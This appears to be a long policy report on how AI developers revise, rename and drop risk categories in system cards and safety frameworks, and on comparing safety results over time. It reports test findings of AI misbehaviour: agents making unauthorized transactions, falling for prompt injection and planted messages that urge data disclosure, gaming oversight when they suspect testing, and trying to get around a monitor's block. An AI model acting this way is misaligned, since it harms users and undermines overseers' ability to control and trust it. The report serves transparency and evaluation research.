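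| Interactions with other systems | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, under other headings | Tests of agents, including prompt injection | Institutions that make the same mistake because they use the same model |
| Overreliance | GPT-4o, August 2024, in a passage on attachment | Emotional reliance, a neighbouring harm | Users who fail to notice errors |

### Economic impacts

OpenAI expected GPT-4 and its successors to affect even jobs that require years of experience, such as legal services. It cited research in which AI had helped call center workers, writers and programmers, but warned that automation had historically increased inequality. Some workers might lose their jobs, and others might earn less because they would be competing with a cheap model.

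OpenAI also saw a risk to competition between businesses, because ChatGPT gave only one answer to each question. If everyone who asked for the best bagel shop in New York got the same name, that shop would gain an advantage over equally good rivals.

OpenAI promised to monitor economic effects through experiments with workers, surveys of users and companies, and a program that gave researchers access to its models. The conclusion of the *GPT-4* card also referred readers to OpenAI's separate work on the economy and the labor market.

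In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI listed economic impacts among possible large-scale transformations, cited a few studies, and then discussed other subjects, such as health and science. In 2025 it released GDPval, which compares models with professionals on work tasks from 44 occupations.

GDPval is a successor to part of the heading. It improves on the 2023 section, in which OpenAI relied on other people's research and conversations with launch partners. But it measures how well a model does a task, not how many people lose work, how wages change or which shops a chatbot recommends. The subject has moved to separate research, and the question about competition seems to have been dropped.

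### Acceleration

In 2023, "acceleration" meant a race between developers that weakens safety standards. OpenAI cited this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4. Its forecasters favoured a quieter launch, but OpenAI said recent releases had shown that keeping quiet can have limited effect, especially when a model has new abilities that anyone can try. It called its forecasting method experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. No later OpenAI card appears to contain such a forecast.

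The GPT-4o card used "acceleration" to refer to scientific progress, not competition between developers. OpenAI discussed how the model could speed up science, from routine help for researchers to the invention of new theories. It treated this largely as a benefit, while noting that people can use some inventions for harm. Someone who searched the cards for "acceleration" might therefore wrongly conclude that OpenAI had kept the earlier category.

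The original concern survives in policy. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI quoted its Charter, which promised that it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and would help it instead. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers a more immediate kind of race. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase.

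This rule is at best a partial successor to the 2023 section on how OpenAI's own launch would affect its rivals, because it does not require OpenAI to estimate whether a release will speed up the race. It governs how OpenAI responds to rivals, and it permits, under conditions, the kind of weakening that the GPT-4 card warned about.

### Interactions with other systems

This heading covered what GPT-4 could do with tools, harmful feedback between systems, and institutions that rely on the same model. Of these topics, testing with tools has since grown the most.

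In 2023 a red teamer connected GPT-4 to chemistry software and tried to buy a compound that the model had proposed. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package reached the tester's home. OpenAI did not know whether the supplier had made a mistake or had relied on the tester's university position.

In the Astra card, OpenAI put its tests of agents with tools under the headings "Robustness" and "Alignment". In simulated office work, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of cases when it had no instructions about when to ask for approval, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 38%. With instructions, the rates fell to 4.3% and 7.4%.

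OpenAI also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an agent will read and follow them. Astra resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own attacks. Gray Swan, an outside security company, used 1,810 selected attacks and allowed 15 attempts in each scenario. It estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol. The two tests used different attacks, but Gray Swan's result suggests that a model can resist nearly all attacks on average and still have a real chance of failing when an attacker keeps trying.

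In the 2023 chemistry experiment, the tools helped the user get a compound the user wanted. In a prompt injection, an outsider turns the agent against its user. Both fit the old heading, but the threats are different, so neither result can serve as an update of the other.

The Astra card also has a newer subsection on contact between AI agents. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and planted a message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Of the runs in which the agent found the board, Astra engaged with it in 27% and never took the improper actions, while Sol engaged in 84% and took them in 52%.

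This comes close to the 2023 warning about feedback between systems, but OpenAI wrote the messages in advance, so the test could not show how two agents would influence each other over time. OpenAI also acknowledged that its measurements omit messages between agents working for the same user, a behaviour it had noticed in internal testing.

The bank example has no evident successor. Testing a single agent cannot reveal correlated decisions, because the danger comes from many institutions relying on similar answers. The same is true of algorithmic collusion, another example from the GPT-4 card, in which companies' pricing software can keep prices high without any agreement between them.

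### Overreliance

OpenAI warned that too much trust in a model could lead people to miss its mistakes or lose their own skills. It expected the problem to grow as models improved and their errors became harder to spot. Some of its early studies suggested that even GPT-4's cautious phrasing could make people trust the model more.

The nearest later category to overreliance is emotional reliance. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI mentioned overreliance in a passage about users who seemed to be forming a bond with the model. One user told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI has since put more work into the emotional side, and by October 2025 it had consulted more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

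A lonely person can depend on a chatbot that makes no factual errors, and an accountant with no emotional attachment to the chatbot can fail to check a wrong figure. Tests of emotional reliance would miss the accountant's problem, and hallucination tests would count the wrong figure without measuring whether the accountant noticed it. Of the four headings, overreliance has come closest to disappearing.

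### Risks tied to voice

Some headings depend on what a product can do. The GPT-4o card has several headings for risks that arise because the model processes and generates speech, including speaker identification, unauthorized voice generation and ungrounded inference.

Unauthorized voice generation was a concern because someone could copy another person's voice to commit fraud or spread false information. In rare cases during testing, the model also unintentionally began to imitate the user's voice. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices made with actors and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the model departs from them. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure, and at most about one in twenty of its alarms was false.

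Ungrounded inference means guessing something about a speaker that a recording cannot establish, such as religion or political views. OpenAI distinguished it from sensitive trait attribution, which means naming a trait that a recording can provide evidence for, such as an accent.

The Astra card has none of these headings, but OpenAI had released voice models with their own card two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), red teamers tested impersonation, speaker identification and the identification of sensitive traits. They found that the models already handled voice cloning and impersonation in line with policy, so OpenAI focused on other areas, such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

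The voice risks are therefore still covered, though without sections of their own. Ungrounded inference may be an exception. The 2026 card does not list it by name, and it is unclear whether the tests of sensitive traits included, for example, guesses about a speaker's intelligence.

Emotional reliance belongs in both kinds of card, because a human-sounding voice may strengthen attachment in ways a text test would miss. GPT-Live-1, the larger of the two voice models, scored 0.82 on emotional reliance in a set of difficult recordings from real users. The model it replaced scored 0.88, but OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

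A reader may need two cards to understand the other risks of a single spoken conversation. The GPT-Live models can pass complex work to OpenAI's other models, and OpenAI then relies on the safety training of the model that does the work. The voice card contains only a short judgement that the voice models could not plausibly reach High in any Tracked Category on their own. Evidence about the other model's biology or hacking capabilities is in that model's card.

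### Headings that left Anthropic's and Google's cards

Anthropic tested Claude 3 for autonomous replication under its safety policy. In October 2024 the company replaced its main replication threshold with one for AI research, so its system cards no longer needed a separate replication result to show compliance. The policy may still cover part of this risk, because the threshold for misaligned systems added in February 2026 could apply to a model that copies itself to escape control. It is less clear which threshold would apply if a criminal deliberately set up a model to copy itself.

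Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds in February 2026, but its usage policy still forbids work on them. Readers did not lose any test results, because Anthropic had not published those from the government's 2025 tests.

Google's long 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 had a separate part on representational harms, such as stereotypes and demeaning portrayals. The safety tables in the Gemini 2.5 model cards have no row for them. Google's development policies, which are separate from the cards, already covered fairness and hate speech in 2023, but readers cannot tell from the newer tables whether a model is more biased than its predecessor.

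Google also removed persuasion and deception from its main list of test results, where they had a row in the longer edition of the first Gemini report. It has since renamed persuasion "harmful manipulation" and moved it to its Frontier Safety Framework, and it described its tests of Gemini 3 Pro in a separate report under that framework. Self-proliferation, from the same early table, is a less certain case because it still appears in Google's security measures but not in its thresholds.

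Because Google uses two documents, these moves are easy to misread. Someone who compared the table in the first Gemini report with a short model card from 2025 might record several categories as removed when they had only been moved. A reader who found manipulation in a framework report might make the opposite mistake and expect to find bias there too, but the framework has no level for bias.

Anthropic's removals are hard to identify because the company publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, which may not coincide with a model's release. Suppose a card published in March had no section on automated research, but a Risk Report in June had a long one. A reader comparing the March card with an earlier one would record a removal and could not correct it until June. If Anthropic had released another model in the meantime, the reader would also have to work out which model the report's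 evidence concerned.

### Narrow cards and societal risks

There are good reasons to keep societal effects out of system cards. A card covers one model or family, but if illustrators lose work, the cause may be a dozen models from several companies, and the employment figures will be published long after each release. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI could do little more than summarise studies of older systems and say what it planned to measure. Separate research can follow the same workers for years. A narrower card can also cover a risk in the product where it is most relevant, as with speaker identification in voice models.

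But separate research has no fixed schedule, so a company can stop producing economic studies without leaving an obvious gap. Developers usually publish a card with each major model, so readers can at least see when a section is missing. The GPT-4 card could have started a regular series of results on economic effects, acceleration and overreliance, but the later cards did not continue it.

How much the loss of a heading matters depends on when evidence about the risk becomes available. Most evidence about effects on jobs comes after a model is released, so a yearly study would probably be more informative than a section in every card. Correlated decisions by banks are similar, because a developer can study them only once many institutions use the model.

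Acceleration is different because a forecast of how a launch will affect rivals is useful only before the launch, so a later study cannot replace it. OpenAI could also test for overreliance before release, for example by planting errors in a model's answers and counting how many people notice them. It surveyed thousands of people for its 2024 study of GPT-4o's persuasive voice, so it could run an overreliance test of that size.

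## Whether developers announce changes to their risk lists

A missing or renamed category is much easier to follow if the developer announces the change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and gave none more than 34%. It warned that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakened commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted how many changes to a framework were missing from the developer's own account.

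### How Zhu counted silent changes

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with each developer's account of every revision. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

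Zhu first matched each commitment in the earlier version to its counterpart in the later one and marked it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Zhu marked commitments found only in the later version as additions. A relocated commitment now appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

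The next step was to exclude immaterial changes. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how firmly the company is bound, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording alone did not count. Dropping an item from a list counted if the list began with "including", but not if it began with "for example".

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn of each material change. Zhu counted a change as announced if the developer identified the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, and the direction of the change. A change was partly announced if the developer identified the commitment or group but not the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft reported "adjusting" how often it would discuss improvements to its framework, but not that the interval had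 doubled from six months to twelve. Zhu classed all other changes as silent.

The two silent revision rates differ only in how they treat partly announced changes:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 42 material changes in OpenAI's 2025 revision. OpenAI announced 18 of them, partly announced 14 and left out 10. The lenient rate of unannounced changes counts only the 10 left out and is 24%. Adding the 14 partly announced changes gives the strict rate of 57% (24 of 42).

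### What the developers left out

Four of the twelve pairs come from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so the rates cover only the other eight, which contain 392 material changes. Of these changes, 252 (64%) were unannounced on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. The table gives the results for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
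|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 (April 2025) | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |

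Google DeepMind has both the highest and the lowest rates in the table, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Long explanations did not lower the rate much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but left 58 of 86 changes unannounced on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 had six items and 358 words, and left a smaller share unannounced. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate tended to be lower when a developer listed more separate items, but eight pairs are too few to measure that relationship precisely.

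Of the changes Zhu studied, those to the scope of testing (which abilities or risk areas a developer promises to evaluate) are closest to this report's subject. Zhu found 28 of them in revisions that came with an account of what had changed. On the strict reading, the accounts did not mention 46% of these changes, the lowest rate among the nine types of commitment. Developers may announce them more readily because readers would notice a missing risk category sooner than a missing detail of method. But the margin of error puts the rate anywhere from 30% to 64%, and Zhu drew no conclusions from differences between types.

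One of the silent changes directly affected a risk list. Anthropic had promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards than its ASL-2 standard but whose thresholds it had not yet settled. The list served much the same purpose as OpenAI's Research Categories. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account.

### Weakened commitments

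Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. The share falls to 70% without the commitments that moved in both directions. Developers also added 173 commitments, so these figures do not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. In OpenAI's revision, 30 changes were towards weaker commitments and two were towards stronger ones. Google DeepMind's latest revision was an exception, strengthening ten commitments and weakening six.

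On the strict reading, 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the rates were 33% and 30%. Developers were about equally likely to omit weakenings and strengthenings entirely, but they described the weakenings less fully.

Much of the strict gap comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. Without its two revisions, the strict rates would be 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The pattern is therefore less general than it appears from the headline figures, although the direction is the same in seven of the eight pairs.

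Google DeepMind only partly announced that it had weakened a threshold for AI research. Version 2.0 of its framework described AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 removed the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". Flynn and colleagues wrote in the announcement that Google had sharpened its thresholds. A reader would have known that the definitions had changed, but would probably not have guessed that this one no longer included a figure.

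Zhu makes no claim about motive. The people who write a change log may describe a revision by theme, as they understood it, and lose sight of the individual promises under each theme. That would explain why so many changes go unannounced, but not why weakenings go unannounced more often. Zhu thinks this difference fits research on organisations that display their formal commitments to outsiders and say less about loosening them. It could also arise innocently, if the people writing the log are keen on the new measures.

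### How far to trust the rates

Language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Zhu also re-examined the 249 rows on which repeat runs by the model disagreed with the existing codes. No other person coded the data independently. Every model involved was a version of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study.

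The re-examination and a further check cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but moved the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on where a coder draws the line between a vague mention and none. Two other Claude models mostly agreed with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement on whether a developer had announced, partly announced or omitted a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial.

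The rates would be lower if Zhu had counted changed sections instead of changed commitments. If a section counted as announced when the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate would fall to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Zhu had no comparable figures for other regulated standards, so the study cannot establish whether 64% is unusually high.

The main limitation for risk lists is that Zhu counted commitments, not categories. Removing one category might end one commitment or a dozen, and redefining a category without changing any commitment would not count. Zhu also did not trace Google DeepMind's revision from version 1.0 to 2.0, in which its separate autonomy domain apparently disappeared. Like Stelling and colleagues, Zhu left out system cards, where most of the headings discussed so far appeared and disappeared.

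### OpenAI's change log of April 2025

OpenAI disclosed its removal of persuasion in a log of twelve key changes at the end of its 2025 Preparedness Framework. In the fourth entry, it named the policies it would use to handle persuasion outside the framework and recorded the move of nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories. It gave its reasons in a separate box beside the category tables. The log also included changes that critics were likely to dislike, such as giving safety drills lower priority.

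Zvi still told readers not to rely on the log, which he called incomplete. He also objected that OpenAI had removed its explicit mention of "unknown unknowns", a change the log doesn't list. He argued that the earlier framework had treated unidentified dangers as a threat in themselves, while under the new one OpenAI would revise the document once it had identified them. This weakness is common, as Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve developers scores near zero for commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

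Two other omissions make OpenAI's categories harder to trace. The log lists AI Self-improvement, Long-range Autonomy, and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, but OpenAI explains only in the separate box that all three came from Model autonomy. The log also doesn't mention that OpenAI had lowered the cybersecurity threshold for Critical, the level it later assigned to GPT-6 Astra.

Zhu identified further gaps. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to deepen its testing. By 2025 only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the twelve items covered the change. Under a new footnote, a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Zhu classed this footnote as a silent weakening.

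When the framework came out, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who read the log could see that persuasion had been removed, but it took a specialist to spot the footnote on fine-tuned models.

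### The renamed section in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI has also added a dated change log to the GPT-6 Astra system card. On September 9, 2026, six days after publishing the card, OpenAI recorded "naming and substance updates" to a section now called "Verbalized Metagaming and Oversight Gaming".

Metagaming occurs when a model thinks about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and not only about the task. OpenAI added the word "verbalized" to stress that it can measure this only when the model writes such thoughts in its reasoning. Oversight gaming is narrower, because the model must also act on those thoughts in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. For example, a model might leave a forbidden target alone only because it suspects the testers planted it. The model would pass, but the result would reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

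In the section itself, OpenAI explains that "oversight gaming" replaces the previous system card's term, "undermining evaluation validity", because the new term describes the mechanism more specifically. This gives readers enough information to find the earlier results. The log is less complete. OpenAI did not record the section's original heading there. It also removed a chart comparing the metrics, "to reduce confusion", so someone who reads only the current card cannot see what the chart showed.

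OpenAI also explained some changes from earlier cards. It named two prompt injection tests that it had retired because recent models scored too high for them to be useful. It also expanded the kinds of misaligned behaviour it tracks in simulated coding work from six to eleven, to be more comprehensive. But the change log covers only edits made after publication, so it doesn't record headings that OpenAI left out from the start, such as privacy and persuasion.

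A change log for one document may not cover changes to related ones. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had changed several benchmark results in its launch post for Astra by the evening after publication. The system card's change log begins five days later and covers only the card.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic and Google explain the headings they drop from their cards, because both studies of revisions cover only frameworks. A framework's change log can explain a missing heading only if the category was once part of the framework. Anthropic replaced its replication threshold in a policy revision that came with an eleven-item account of the changes, so that account is a natural place to look for the reason. Google's tests for stereotypes and demeaning portrayals were never part of its Frontier Safety Framework,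 so if the model cards did not explain why Google dropped them, the framework's list of updates would not either.

### Marked-up versions

Anthropic has published redlines (copies with every edit marked) for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu checked the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it showed all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries of the same revision missed two of the five on a strict reading. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision.

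A redline has drawbacks too. This one contained 15 marked passages, six of them purely editorial, and readers had to work out which edits mattered. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic did not publicly state whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. When a company rewrites most of a document, as Anthropic did for version 3.0, a redline may also be too cluttered to help much.

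Developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements and counted two as material. One of those, at Meta, narrowed the whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones. The replacements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind changed only details such as punctuation, links and the spelling of a name.

### What the law requires

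California and the European Union both regulate how developers revise their frameworks. The table shows both sets of rules, as Zhu describes them, beside OpenAI's promise in its Frontier Governance Framework.

| Source | What must accompany a change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A change log stating how and why the framework changed | Five business days, to the EU's AI Office |
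| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publication of the modified framework with a justification, if the change is material | 30 days |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | A published change log with changes and justifications, for material updates | 30 days |

The Code also requires developers that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once a year. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The state's act also does not define "material modification".

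Zhu objects that a company can satisfy both sets of rules with a general description. A justification of why a framework changed, or a log of how it changed, need not list each altered promise. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign of improvement.

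Anthropic recorded in the change log of its Frontier Compliance Framework that it had revised the risk tiers for all four of its systemic risks in March 2026 and introduced "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk that has no threshold in its voluntary policy. But it has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so outsiders cannot check the log against the old text. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits from the Responsible Scaling Policy to the framework, but did not say so when it described the policy's revision.

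Zhu proposes that developers should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. A redline would meet this duty, although Zhu concedes that a company could mark every edit and still leave readers to find the important ones. The main argument for the duty is that auditors compare a company's conduct with its current promises, so auditors who have only the latest text will treat each unannounced weakening as the normal standard. The AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could compare the versions itself.

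The proposal is sound, but companies would still decide how to describe the direction of a change. Google DeepMind, for example, could have listed its AI research threshold as "sharpened". Requiring the old and new wording side by side would mostly solve this problem. The duty should also extend to system cards, with a short entry for each risk heading the developer has dropped, merged or renamed since its last comparable card. Neither set of rules, as Zhu describes it, requires this.

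OpenAI's promise to explain changes applies to the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. The promise may not cover OpenAI's most important list, the Tracked Categories, which are in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI promises only to review that framework at least once a year. If it removes or merges a Tracked Category in the rewrite that Axios reported, it may not have to explain the change unless it also changes the Frontier Governance Framework.

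## Comparing models over time when categories change

A complete change log would show whether a risk heading had been renamed, merged or dropped, but it would not make the results under the old and new headings comparable. If one model scores 95% in its system card and its successor scores 90% in the next, the successor may be less safe, or the developer may have written harder questions.

### What breaks a series of results

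Results form a continuous series only while the developer measures the same thing in the same way. The table lists five changes that can interrupt the series, with examples from OpenAI.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six kinds of misaligned behaviour in simulated coding work became eleven | A model can collect more flags without behaving worse |
| Test | New benchmarks replaced the old cybersecurity tests | The two scores have no questions in common |
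| Grader | An AI agent now checks the cause of each software flaw that a model reports finding | The same answer can earn a different score |
| Model version | Figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in the GPT-6 Astra card may come from a later version than the one tested at launch | One model can have two scores |
| Threshold | OpenAI reworded the Critical level for cybersecurity in April 2025 | A rating can change while the ability stays the same |

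Between the Sol and Astra cards, OpenAI changed both the scoring and the computing setup for ExploitBench, a public test of exploit building on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI said the changes raised scores slightly but gave no figure.

A small difference in scoring rules can look like a change in ability when a reader compares figures from two cards. Astra's score of 55.8% on the virology questions rises to 63.1% if refusals count as right answers. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the questions, excluded refusals and reported 57.8% on its virology test for a pre-release version.

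### Warnings from the three developers

OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards, but this warning does not cover older models whose scores it repeats in the Astra card's table. Comparing Astra with Sol within that table is reasonable because OpenAI gives both scores for that purpose.

A reader could compare Astra with an older model indirectly, using one card to compare Astra with Sol and the previous card to compare Sol with its predecessor. If both tests cover the same behaviour, this may show the direction of change, but it cannot show its total size. The comparison is also less reliable because the two cards may describe different versions of Sol.

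The prompt injection scores in the Astra card cannot be linked to the earlier series, because the card gives no final scores on the two saturated tests that OpenAI retired, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling". The new series began with the GPT-5.6 card and uses attacks generated by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system. Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks hidden in outside content, a slightly lower rate than Astra's. One of the new tests is already close to saturation, as Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions.

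Google DeepMind similarly warns in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, a model card from May 2026, that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in previous Gemini cards. It describes refining its automated tests to reduce false positives and negatives, and updating its sets of queries. Google has often reported safety scores as changes from an earlier model, and readers can't simply add up the changes in successive cards if Google measured them with different tests.

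Anthropic has also announced changes to its tests. In the 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that it had updated its multi-turn evaluations to keep up with new threats, and that the model's overall performance was comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. That comparison is sound if Anthropic ran both models on the updated tests, but not if it took the older model's scores from that model's own card. The card for Claude Opus 5 also includes an evaluation of harmful influence campaigns that Anthropic calls "updated". Readers need to know what changed before they can compare its results with earlier ones.

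### Danger, safeguards and attention

Readers may compare system cards over time to learn whether models have become more dangerous, whether safeguards have improved, or whether a developer still looks for a given risk, and each question needs different evidence.

To find out whether a model could do more harm, evaluators have to test its abilities with as few refusals and filters as possible. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities with OpenAI's production filters turned off. For some Critical-level biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which, unlike the public version, does not refuse dangerous requests. Even these tests measure only part of the danger, which also depends on who uses the model and what else they need to cause harm.

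Evaluators should assess safeguards by testing the model with them in place. SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

A single score can reflect both what a model knows and how often it refuses. Scores that count refusals as correct answers rise when a model refuses more often, even if it knows no more. OpenAI attributed some very large jumps in Astra's biology scores mostly to safety training. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, also says the few large increases are probably artifacts of this adjustment.

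The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a related difficulty with Claude Fable 5. A score without Anthropic's safety classifiers measures a version the public cannot use, while a score with them can become outdated whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers. Anthropic may also change what its safeguards are meant to block. It designed those of Claude Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as those of Fable 5, except for some vulnerability discovery. A test that still counted such help as a failure would make the safeguards look weaker, although Anthropic had loosened the rule on purpose.

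A list of risk categories partly shows what a developer tests for, but not how its models have changed. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, readers could tell that the company no longer promised regular tests of it, but not whether its models had become more or less persuasive. A heading that stays is also weak evidence that testing has continued at the same level, because a developer can keep the heading and run fewer tests under it.

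### How health statistics handle a new list

Health agencies have long had to compare figures across changing categories. They sort deaths by cause using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which goes through a major revision about every 10 to 20 years. When the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999, the number of categories grew from about 5,000 to 8,000, and some rules for choosing the underlying cause of death changed. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *Caution on Assessing Trends in Causes of Death* warns that such a change can create misleading differences between years and hide real ones.

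Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the break by classifying the same deaths twice. They took deaths from 1996 that already had a cause under the ninth revision and assigned each a cause under the tenth. They then calculated a comparability ratio for each cause:

Comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new revision ÷ deaths assigned to it under the old revision

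The number of deaths attributed to septicemia, a severe infection involving the blood, rose from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.1949. The increase of almost 20% came entirely from the new classification, because both counts covered the same set of deaths.

*Comparability ratio*, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists final ratios from 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia to 1.5812 for Alzheimer disease. The ratio of 0.6974 means that influenza and pneumonia became about 30% less likely to count as the underlying cause. Anderson and colleagues explain that the new rules treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, so the death is often attributed to one of those conditions instead. Renaming alone can have very little effect. "Suicide" became "Intentional self-harm", and its ratio is 1.0022.

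To compare 1998 with 1999, statisticians multiply the 1998 death rate by the comparability ratio. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* uses the state's septicemia deaths as an example. The adjusted number for 1998 is 379, close to the actual number for 1999, 376. Dividing 379 by the ratio gives an original 1998 count of about 317, so without the adjustment, septicemia deaths would have seemed to rise by nearly a fifth in one year.

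Anderson and colleagues point out that a ratio of exactly 1 can hide large, offsetting movements into and out of a category. CDC also cautions that a ratio for the whole population may not suit a particular age group, race or sex. Similarly, an average across all users could be misleading for an AI model that behaves differently in different languages.

The work is also labor-intensive. Software could not classify about 20% of the 1996 records under the new rules. Anderson and colleagues set aside more than 450,000 records for people to code by hand, and only 13,703 were ready in time for the first results. But the study gave readers a way to continue old series. State of Michigan's *Underlying Cause of Death* warns, in almost the same words as Google, that figures from the two revisions are "not directly comparable", but adds that comparability ratios solve the problem.

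### An invented example with two AI tests

The same method can link two AI safety tests. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer replaces an old test with a harder one and runs Model A on both. Model A fails 8% of the old test and 12% of the new one, so the ratio is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. The developer runs the next model, Model B, only on the new test, and it fails 9%.

| Invented model | Failures on the old test | Failures on the new test |
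|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 12% |
| Model B | About 6% (estimated) | 9% |

Model B's 9% is equivalent to about 6% on the old test (9% divided by 1.5), down from the earlier model's 8%. Comparing the first published score of each model would wrongly show a rise from 8% to 9%.

The ratio is mainly useful for estimating how models that never took the new test would have done on it. Suppose a model older than both Model A and Model B failed 7% of the old test. Its estimated failure rate on the new test would be 10.5%, so Model B's 9% would be an improvement on that model too. Models A and B both took the new test, so we can see that Model B did better than Model A without using the ratio.

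OpenAI has published enough figures to do this kind of calculation for one test. In the test, a second AI model blocks a command by a coding agent, and OpenAI counts how often the agent tries to get around the decision. Sol did so in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on a slightly updated version, a ratio of about 1.46. GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model, did so in 4.3% of runs on the updated version. Dividing by that ratio gives roughly 3% on the original. Astra made no attempts on either version, so its results don't give a ratio.

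A ratio from one test does not apply to another. In a test with a planted target that models are not supposed to attack, Sol's rate rose from 55.4% to 59.6% after the update, a ratio of only 1.08. OpenAI also described the two counts slightly differently, so this ratio may not reflect the updated test alone.

### When the ratio fails

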